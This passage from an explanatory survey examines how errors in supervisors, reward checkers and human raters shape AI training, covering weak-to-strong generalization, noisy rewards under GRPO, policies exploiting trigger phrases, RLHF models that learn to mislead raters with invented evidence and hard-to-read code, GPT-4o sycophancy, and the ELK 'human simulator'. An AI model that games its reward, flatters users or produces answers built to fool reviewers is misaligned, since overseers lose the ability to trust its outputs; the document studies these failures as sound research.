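Li and Cai give an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures are consistent with a supervisor error made up of components of 4 and 1, and a floor of 2 on the student's error. If the student filters out the large component and reproduces only the small one, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If it reproduces only the large component, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse. A developer who chooses between supervisors by accuracy alone could therefore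 pick the worse one for a particular student.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to make the choice. In another of their examples, every item has three features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor gives an item the score 2u + z + v, but the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. If the true score is u/2 + v, the supervisor weighted v correctly, and dropping it adds 1 to the squared error. If the true score is −u/2 − v, the supervisor gave v the wrong sign, and dropping it reduces the squared error by 3. The supervisor's labels and the trained student are the same in both cases, so finding out whether training helped requires some true labels. Li and Cai also show that the number of true labels needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor depends at most on the number of supervisors, not on how many features the student has.

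The split into inherited and filtered parts is exact only for an ordinary least-squares student. Other linear methods need an extra term, and the theory covers fine-tuning all the parameters of a language model only as an approximation. Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data, though they cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that gains from weak-to-strong training depend on how far the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

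A feature that usually goes with the right answer can also cause errors that a model learns to reproduce. Cows often appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background and mislabel a cow on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a supervisor with this problem. The student model represents the task more efficiently than the supervisor and separates the animal from its background better. Both models could in principle learn the right rule, but they differ in how well they learn it from limited data.

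The result depends on the share of images with unusual backgrounds in the labelled data that trained the supervisor and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. Collecting more images for the supervisor to label is therefore not a reliable remedy.

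The proof concerns linear regression with normally distributed features, but Liu and colleagues report that experiments with real classification tasks agree with it. As a remedy, they propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident after the first round, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better. Across ten pairs of models, this improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training when the shares differed greatly. The method does not require anyone to identify the images with unusual backgrounds.

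A student may also filter out errors because it has too few labels to learn them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show this for a student with the same abilities as its supervisor. Both are linear models trained to fit their data as closely as they can, with no early stopping or other safeguard against copying. The student still outperforms its supervisor when the number of labels falls in an intermediate range, where its limited data may let it learn more of the useful signal than of the noise. With too few labels it learns too little about the task, and with too many it can reproduce the supervisor's errors. The range depends on how noisy the supervisor's training labels were and on how unevenly the data vary in different directions, and it sometimes splits into two intervals.

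Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than its supervisor. Labels and features now both limit what the student can learn, and whichever is scarcer determines how much of the supervisor's error it filters out. When labels are scarcer, the student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of labels stays within a bounded range. When features are scarcer, more labels help, but the student needs a minimum number of features to outperform the supervisor.

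These results also come from simple models, but the pattern appears elsewhere. Students in the OpenAI experiments often improved and then got worse as they saw more weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage. In set B, pooling three similar questions gave a lower overall error rate than pooling 25. When a model can learn to imitate the errors in its labels, more labels are not always better, even if they are free.

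### When the supervisor and student make the same mistake

A model most easily reproduces the errors it already makes, and this happens routinely when it generates its own training signal. A common method samples many answers to a question, treats the most frequent one as correct, and rewards the model for giving it. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (*SIMIT*, 2026) prove that this can't correct a wrong majority when the model trains on each question separately. Their proof assumes an idealised update that raises the probability of rewarded answers while keeping the model close to its previous behaviour.

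Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. If each update triples the odds of the most frequent answer, the model becomes more consistent but less accurate. The wrong answer rises to 75% after one update and 90% after two, while the right answer falls to 15% and then 6%.

Training on many questions together can do better, because what the model learns from one question may change its majority answer to another. Kaya and colleagues compared several such methods on one model, using 17 tests of image understanding. Training the model to agree with its own majority improved scores by an average of 0.6%. Their own method, in which the model writes new questions and answers and then creates matching pictures, improved them by 6.4%. This is consistent with the argument about repeated mistakes, but their method also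 gave the model new training examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from avoiding its old errors.

The confidence loss has a related weakness. It corrects a supervisor's mistake only when the student already leans towards the right answer. If both are wrong, the supervisor's label and the student's prediction push the training target in the same wrong direction.

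## How reinforcement learning exploits rater errors

A student trained on a fixed set of labels can copy mistakes in those labels, but it cannot influence what the raters saw. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that people, reward models or test programs judge. When one of these raters approves a wrong answer, training makes similar answers more likely, so the rater receives more of them in the next round.

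### Selection by approval

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time. Another 38% of its answers are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong but convincing. The rater approves 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and all of the convincing ones. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

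| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincing but wrong | Approval rate, all answers | Approval rate, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 57.9% | 9.75% |
| 1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 87.6% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 91.3% | about 0% | 8.7% | 90.9% | about 100% |
| 20 | 78.5% | about 0% | 21.5% | 92.2% | about 100% |
| 33 | 48.1% | about 0% | 51.9% | 95.2% | about 100% |
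| 50 | 13.4% | about 0% | 86.6% | 98.7% | about 100% |

The first two rounds remove almost all the plain mistakes and raise accuracy from 60% to 96%. After that, the ratio of correct answers to convincing mistakes is multiplied by 0.9 each round, and the convincing mistakes outnumber the correct answers after 33 rounds. The overall approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

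Although the rater judges each kind of answer as she did at the start of training, her false-positive rate rises from 9.75% to nearly 100%. This happens because the model has stopped making obvious mistakes, so the only wrong answers left are ones she can't catch.

If the rater instead approved every wrong answer at her average rate of 9.75%, her error rates at the start would be the same. But correct answers would make up 93.3% of the total after one round and 99.2% after two, and their share would keep approaching 100%.

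If convincing mistakes were 200 times rarer at the start, making up 0.01% of answers instead of 2%, they would still overtake the correct ones after 83 rounds instead of 33. If the policy never produced them, training by approval could not amplify them. The outcome also depends on the rater rejecting some correct answers. If she approved every correct answer, correct answers and convincing mistakes would have equal approval rates, and the mistakes would settle at about 3% of the total.

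Real training resembles this arithmetic but doesn't follow it exactly, because it changes parameters that many questions share. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified mathematical model, GRPO behaves much like natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness spread.

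### Random errors in the reward

If a rater's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, their effect comes down to one number. Give a correct answer a true reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the average reward an answer receives is then

expected reward = J × true reward + false-positive rate,

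where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Suppose a correct answer should earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but the rater accepts 10% of wrong answers (the false-positive rate) and rejects 20% of correct ones (the false-negative rate). A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap between them, J, is 1 minus both error rates, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.7. An answer's average reward is J times its true reward, plus the false-positive rate. Adding the false-positive rate makes no difference, because it is the same for every answer and GRPO compares answers with one another. The same linear formula describes yes/no labels whose error rates differ between classes.

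In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero if J is positive. Random errors then change only the speed of learning. At J = 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors. If J is zero, the reward carries no information and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues found the predicted reversal as J passed through zero in experiments on Python programming with a small model.

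False negatives also slow learning late in training. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When almost every answer is correct and the rater approves all the correct ones, the standard deviation is tiny, so a rare wrong answer receives a large penalty. If the rater also rejects some correct answers, the standard deviation stays large and the penalty is smaller. According to the theory, cutting the remaining mistakes a hundredfold takes about 10 times as many steps without false negatives and about 100 times as many with them.

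The experiments do not fit the theory neatly. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the policy in the same study scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Both kinds of error therefore lowered the score within the run, and false positives lowered it more. Such runs may end before the late stage at which false negatives should do more damage.

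J can also change during training. In the selection example, it starts at 0.90 − 0.0975, or about 0.80, then falls to 0.36 after one round and −0.06 after two, when accuracy stops rising and starts to fall. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as the policy changes, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning. Cai and colleagues point out that their formula assumes error rates don't depend on an answer's content, and that real raters can violate this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes them more likely to approve an answer.

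### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Some policies learn well from very unreliable rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With accurate rewards, the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of problems reversed, it still reached 72.0%, although J was only 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

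Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of reward errors. Its accuracy fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at worst. Tolerance evidently depends on the model as well as on the errors.

A second experiment suggests why Qwen did so well. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Its score still peaked at 70.2%. They conclude that Qwen had mostly learned to solve these problems before reinforcement learning, which only had to bring out a way of working it already knew. If they are right, the run with 40% reversals is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can learn something new from bad rewards. The model eventually exploited the phrase reward by reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space, sometimes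 after finding the right one, and its accuracy declined.

Gupta and Joshi report two further findings that make the Qwen results harder to interpret. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, even though their J was zero, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The model could also reconstruct the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 4% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of them before. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes.

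How the errors are grouped also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on individual answers to have little lasting effect. But Gupta and Joshi report a 2026 study of programming tasks by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In the same study, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run.

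### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They used decimal arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check every answer. They added errors they had designed to this correct checker, then trained policies on the faulty version with a variant of GRPO. They could still measure true accuracy throughout training by using the correct answers.

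Their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, began at about 21% accuracy. After 500 training steps it had reached the following levels.

| Errors in the checker | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | 85.2% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
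| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors lowered this model's score by at most a few points. They hurt the larger OLMo3-7B more, lowering its score from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker rejected half the correct answers. But no random error caused a collapse like the one with "python".

The two trigger words had different effects because the model associated them with different ways of answering. It earned approval with "Certainly" by opening with that word and then doing the arithmetic more or less as before. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned the full reward, so training no longer favoured correct answers and the model stopped improving. The model earned approval with "python" by writing something that looked like a program and then making up its output, so training reinforced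 a habit that produced wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage, the average score difference between answers containing a trigger and other answers to the same question when a correct checker scores them. They tested many three-word phrases on OLMo3-7B, and four of them show how conditional advantage interacts with a phrase's frequency before training.

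| Phrase that guarantees approval | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases accompanied equally poor answers, but the policy used one about twice as often as the other. It stopped using the rarer phrase before it could learn to exploit it. With the more common one, the policy learned to repeat its instructions over and over instead of solving the problem. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word "python" during training, and it learned about as well with that faulty checker as with a correct one.

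The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned approval only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was close to normal. In the selection example, a wrong answer approved half the time loses to a correct answer that is always approved. The wrong answer might still spread early on, when only a fifth of ordinary answers are correct. Something like that seems to have happened when "python" earned approval 80% of the time. The Qwen model's accuracy at first fell toward collapse and began to recover only after about 100 steps.

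A checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a faulty checker that approved wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value, on either side, with one that approved such answers on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but policies trained on it did worse, particularly OLMo, probably because it pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

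False negatives were much less dangerous, even when systematic, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever leads to rejection. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Accuracy improved after a delay. But if a rater rejects all answers on some subject, the policy gets no signal about that subject and cannot improve at it.

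These experiments used artificial triggers and one arithmetic task. The same pattern appeared in the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters. The experiments show that errors of this kind can ruin training, and that a checker's error rate before training doesn't predict whether they will.

### Naturally occurring errors in AI judges and tests

Gupta and Joshi's survey also describes several cases in which policies exploited rater errors that nobody had planted. In one, the rater was a language model that tended to approve any response that opened like reasoning, and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted.

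Other flaws did less harm. One study trained a policy on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. In another study, researchers gave a judge eight biases. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A policy therefore learns to exploit a rater's flaw only if it can produce the answers that benefit from the flaw often enough for training to reinforce them.

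Most of this evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### How a reward model makes random errors permanent

In the experiments with random errors, each rating has a new random error, so a wrong answer may win approval once, but the next similar answer will probably fail. A reward model removes this protection because it learns from a limited set of ratings and then gives the same answer the same score every time. Any random errors it has learned now depend on the answer, so they affect the policy as systematic errors.

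Random rater errors can lead a reward model to score some wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose raters approve 82% of correct answers and, at random, 18% of wrong ones. The training data contain 1,000 rare kinds of wrong answer, such as a particular fallacy in a particular sort of problem, with three rated examples of each. The chance that raters approved all three examples of a given kind is 0.18³, or about 0.6%, so they will have approved every example of about six kinds. A reward model that reproduces these approval rates will score those six kinds above correct answers.

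The reward model's errors may still average zero over all 1,000 kinds, since it scores many of the others too low. But a policy that searches for high scores will tend to find one of the six rather than an average kind. If fresh raters judged each answer instead, they would reject that kind 82% of the time, and the policy would soon stop producing it.

Real reward models reduce the problem by pooling evidence from similar answers, and more data also helps. With 30 examples of each kind instead of three, a wrong answer would almost never get a better record than a correct one by chance. However, the policy may also produce kinds of answer that were absent from the ratings, and the reward model must then extrapolate. A developer can collect new ratings of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. The new ratings would expose the six lucky kinds of answer, because raters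 would now reject most of them, but would not expose an answer that raters reliably misjudge.

Lv and colleagues give some indication of how much errors in reward models matter in practice. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers to open-ended questions and saved three versions, which agreed with held-out human judgments 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained a policy on each version and had GPT-4o compare the policies on 200 questions. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on the most accurate version to the one trained on the middle version by a net margin of only 4%, and to the one trained on the least accurate version by 25%. Lv and colleagues caution that the least accurate version also gave more uniform scores, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap. The three versions came from different points in the same training run, so comparing them is little evidence about the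 effect of random slips in particular.

### Human raters and persuasive mistakes

A policy trained on human judgments can exploit people's errors, possibly by sounding confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than more careful checking did. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers disproportionately more assertive. Together, these findings suggest that an assertive tone is easy for a model to produce and sways many people, though it only makes their approval more likely.

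*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect on raters most directly. The researchers trained language models with standard RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the true labels. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Raters' false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming.

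Without being asked to, the trained models had learned habits that would help a wrong answer pass a quick check. On the reading questions, they invented evidence or quoted it selectively. On the programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and more often passed the simple tests people tried.

In the selection example, a rater's false-positive rate rises for the same reason. The wrong answers are harder to catch, so the rate can rise even if raters are as careful as before. A more capable model could also produce such answers without pressure to deceive. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges approved far more of the wrong solutions written by strong models than of those written by weak ones, though the models hadn't trained against the judges. But Wen and colleagues' models did not become more accurate, so general improvement is a less likely explanation in their case. The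 time limit is a more serious qualification, because an expert with a whole afternoon would catch some of these mistakes. However, companies that collect ratings in bulk rarely pay for that much time per answer.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

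Someone who enjoys flattery may be reporting her reaction accurately when she gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up. The rating becomes an error when the developer treats it as a judgment of whether the answer was good. This error is systematic because it depends on how agreeable the answer is.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked favourable, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the quantitative results. Users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a trial, so user trials are poor at detecting it. However, OpenAI reconstructed its account after the event. The update combined several changes, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data.

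### Mistakes that reviewers miss

AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the work of AI safety research, with people or other models reviewing the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation would concentrate these systems' mistakes where reviewers miss them.

The selection example supports part of this argument almost by definition, because any process that removes the mistakes reviewers catch will leave mostly mistakes they don't catch. Convincing mistakes start at 5% of all mistakes (2 out of 40), then rise to about half after one round and about 95% after two. As reviewers find fewer problems, they will also have less reason to keep looking.

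Over the same two rounds, the total share of wrong answers fell from 40% to about 4%. Convincing mistakes rose only from 2% to 3.9% of answers, so the trained policy would still be the sensible choice of the two. For convincing mistakes to outnumber correct answers later, reviewers must approve them more often than correct work. That could well happen in research, where a correct result may be unfamiliar or hard to follow while a mistaken one fits what reviewers expect. In a field where reviewers recognise nearly all correct work, the share of convincing mistakes would level off while still low.

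The experiments also only partly support the argument. Wen and colleagues found the predicted rise in false positives with human raters, and Egashira and colleagues showed that a single reliable trigger can ruin a policy. But policies never exploited two of the eight biases planted in a judge, and the leaky programming tests did not get leakier in use. None of these policies was doing research. Gupta and Joshi found studies that audited the checks used for long autonomous tasks, but none that trained a policy with them.

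Adding a second reviewer can reduce some mistakes but speed up the spread of those that neither reviewer can see. Suppose both must approve, each independently approves 90% of correct work, and the second catches half of the convincing mistakes that the first misses. Correct work then passes 81% of the time and those mistakes only 50%, so training favors correct work. But suppose 0.01% of the policy's answers contain a mistake that neither reviewer can see. These answers always pass, and they overtake the correct ones after 42 rounds, compared with 83 under one reviewer, because two reviewers reject more correct work.

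## Whether training produces a predictor of human judgment or of truth

The convincing mistakes in the selection example spread even though the policy had no information about the rater. A more capable model could earn high ratings more directly, by predicting what raters will say. It would then reproduce the raters' errors along with their correct judgments. Since at least 2015, AI safety researchers have worried that training on human judgments produces this kind of model instead of one that gives its best estimate of the truth.

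### Christiano's two kinds of generalization

Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization" imagines a system that learns to label videos from examples labeled by people. The system might become a human classifier, which predicts the label a person would give by modeling that person. Or it might become a generative model, which connects descriptions with videos roughly as a person's brain does, using something like that person's own understanding of the world.

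The human classifier and the generative model would both label an ordinary video of an apple correctly. But suppose a video shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". Some people would take the money, so the human classifier might answer "apple". The generative model would not, because the video contains no apple. A single odd video does little harm, but a program that searched for the videos with the highest apple scores from the human classifier would find bribes, threats and tricks.

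Christiano thought the result would depend on the learner's measure of simplicity. A search for the shortest program tends to find the human classifier, while a search for the smallest circuit tends to find the generative model. This is probably because a short program can describe a world with people in it and then run for as long as necessary, while a circuit's size includes every operation, so simulating a person would make it enormous. Training a neural network is neither kind of search, so we can't tell from this which result to expect in practice.

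### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more detailed case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions make the video look good by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the video.

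Christiano and his co-authors therefore want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to answer such questions confidently. Two very different reporters would do well on those scenes.

The direct translator translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching description. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer. If a thief has taken the diamond and left the camera showing a picture of it, the direct translator answers that the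 diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Training adjusts a model according to its outputs. If people answered every training question correctly, the two reporters would give the same outputs and have the same loss, however many questions there were, so training would favour neither. If people made some mistakes, training would favour the human simulator, which would have the lower loss because it copies the mistakes while the direct translator corrects them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside because the problem remains without them.

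### Yudkowsky's item 20

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his "List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20 he writes that human raters make systematic errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and concludes that the best explanation of their ratings must predict those errors too. He presents this as a fact about the environment that holds whatever the design of the learner. He also writes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings would kill the people who gave them.

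Getting from rater mistakes to a harmful model takes four premises:

1. Human errors are regular enough to predict.
2. The best predictor of human ratings therefore predicts the errors.
3. Training produces something close to that predictor.
4. The difference between that predictor and the truth matters in the situations where people use the model.

Item 20 covers only what happens if a system optimises hard for the labels. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out to Eli Tyre that item 20 is compatible with ordinary training working well. For example, someone might label many examples of happy and unhappy people, train an AI system on them, and get a system that promotes happiness.

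### Are human errors regular?

Some rater errors are clearly systematic. Crowd workers mislabeled certain kinds of deer photograph more than others, and retina specialists tended to miss the same small signs of disease. Wentworth adds that in happiness research, people's reports during an activity don't closely match what they predicted beforehand or remember afterwards. He might spend 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, yet the lines make up perhaps 30% of his memories. He cites much of this research from memory, so the details are better treated as illustrations than as findings.

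A reader of the dialogue offers an example that fits Yudkowsky's description more closely. Most people would say there is no limit to what we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. Nobody could run a health service that way, but the answer sounds right, and the mistake takes only one sentence to describe.

For chatbots, the most relevant errors are probably those raters make about things they have no means or time to check. They may share a popular false belief, approve detailed citations without looking them up, or like advice whose harms appear only years later. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which worked well at first but did terrible long-term harm.

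Many other errors are slips or depend on who gave the label. Even errors that depend on the item can be hard to predict from simple features, as Chew and colleagues found with their sentence pairs. The premise is therefore true of only some errors. The argument can still proceed, but it covers only mistakes that are both common and easy to describe.

### Does the best predictor repeat the errors?

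With unlimited data, the ideal predictor gives each label a probability equal to the share of raters who would choose it, so it predicts their errors too. But its most probable answer to a yes/no question is the one most raters would give, so that answer is wrong only where most raters are wrong.

A model trained on human judgments won't necessarily repeat people's predictable mistakes. If people are 20 percentage points more likely to err on long questions than on short ones, but are still usually right on both, a model can learn this pattern perfectly and still give the true answer every time by choosing the answer most people would give.

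Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, raised a related objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should lead to death rather than slightly worse performance, since networks learn to read digits even when random labels greatly outnumber correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues' results support her when the right answer is still the most common label, but not when most raters share a misconception.

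The one-half threshold also gives less protection when a policy writes the answers. A rater may judge typical answers well, but the policy can search among thousands of possible answers to the same question. If most raters would reject every wrong answer and approve every correct one, no wrong answer could get a higher approval rate than a correct one. But a single exception among the answers the policy might find may be enough to give a wrong answer the higher rate, as with the convincing mistakes in the selection example.

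### Why rater errors may be easy to learn

Much of the disagreement is about whether training gets close to the best predictor of ratings. Davis continued to write as Simplicia in the comments on his dialogue, while Wentworth took over as Doomimir. Wentworth said that he wouldn't necessarily endorse everything he wrote in character.

He argues that many rater mistakes are simple to learn. A person can easily see that a bribe might change a label, so a system that couldn't work this out would be less capable than a person in an important respect. A model also doesn't need a complete theory of its raters, since it can learn their mistakes one at a time. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching. Pretraining should make such mistakes easier to learn, because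 internet text is full of human opinions and reactions.

A small calculation shows how quickly a learner can pick up a simple error. Suppose two models both know the true answers to the hard questions in set B. One assumes that raters mislabel them at random 18% of the time, and the other knows that raters get them wrong 70% of the time. When a rater gives a wrong label, the better-informed model had assigned it 70% and the other only 18%. When a rater gives a correct label, the figures are 30% and 82%. On average, each label provides

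0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.18) + 0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.82) ≈ 0.94 bits

of evidence for the better-informed model, where one bit doubles the odds in its favour.

Suppose the raters' mistake takes 50 extra bits to describe, and the learner halves a model's starting odds for each extra bit. A model that includes the mistake starts at a disadvantage of about 10¹⁵ to 1, but 53 labels on hard questions are enough to cancel it. A mistake that someone can describe in a sentence therefore takes few labels to learn if it occurs often.

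Rare or complicated mistakes take more labels to learn. If the questions that elicit a mistake make up one in 10,000 of the training set, collecting 53 of them takes about 530,000 labels. If the mistake takes 5,000 bits to describe, learning it takes a hundred times as many labels. Neural networks don't follow this idealised calculation, but it gives a reason to expect that a model trained on limited data will learn its raters' common, simple errors long before the rest.

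### What pretraining changes

Simplicia replies that the robot learned everything from ratings, while a language model learns most of what it can do from text before anyone rates it. The ratings only adjust its behaviour. If pretraining has already given the model a usable idea of a correct answer, a modest number of mostly correct labels may be enough to get it to use that idea, without teaching it much about the raters. Christiano and colleagues also found it plausible at first sight that the most natural way for a model to answer questions would be to directly translate what it already understands.

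Davis also points to the penalty that RLHF commonly places on moving away from the pretrained model. An early OpenAI experiment on summaries varied this penalty. As the policy moved further from the pretrained model, people at first liked its summaries more and then less, while the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. Moderate training therefore gave better results than maximizing the predicted score.

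Wentworth objects that people judged these summaries too. The experiment can show where a reward model departs from human judgment but not where human judgment departs from the truth, which would require a better standard than the training labels. He thinks OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments had the right design, because the researchers had the correct answers and the weak supervisor did not. The results partly support both sides, since students usually outperformed their supervisors but also copied some of their mistakes.

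The penalty also discourages some behaviour much more than others. It depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. If the pretrained model would give a certain convincing mistake 2% of the time, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of ln 50, or about 3.9. If the pretrained model would give some bizarre answer once in a billion times, the penalty for always giving that answer is about 20.7. The penalty therefore protects better against strange behaviour than against the mistakes people commonly make in writing, and raters are likely to share those mistakes.

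Davis then asks why chatbots don't threaten or bribe their raters. When he asked GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, how to get good ratings, it listed eight ways, with paying for wrong labels seventh. The model could describe the strategy but evidently didn't use it. Davis argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward, which is different from planning how to get reward.

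Wentworth's simpler explanation is that threats and bribes from a chatbot don't work, because raters know it can't hurt or pay them. He recalls a scouting exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist, and only two succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and the other, Wentworth himself, tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. Threats and empty promises failed. We should therefore expect models to exploit raters through answers that only look right, which are much harder to notice than bribes.

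This is a good reply to the argument from missing bribes, and Wen and colleagues later found behaviour of the kind it predicts, when training made their models more convincing but not more accurate. But such behaviour may not be as dangerous as Doomimir supposes. Simplicia expects some flattery and agrees that it is a problem, but she doubts that it resembles a plan to take control of the rating process. She also expects developers to find and fix many failures while models are still too weak to do irreversible harm. Wentworth answers that mistakes that fool raters are the kind developers tend to miss, so repeated testing may fix them slowly or not at all.

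Pretraining could favor either outcome because it teaches a model both about the subject and about what people believe about it. The balance may also depend on how the model represents the world. In one example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the predictor represents the world as a grid of tiny cells. To find a diamond, the direct translator has to match every cell in the diamond's pattern, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator uses coarser observations and its computation grows more slowly, so it needs less computation than the direct translator when the pattern is large enough. ARC's *ELK prize results* also considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster.

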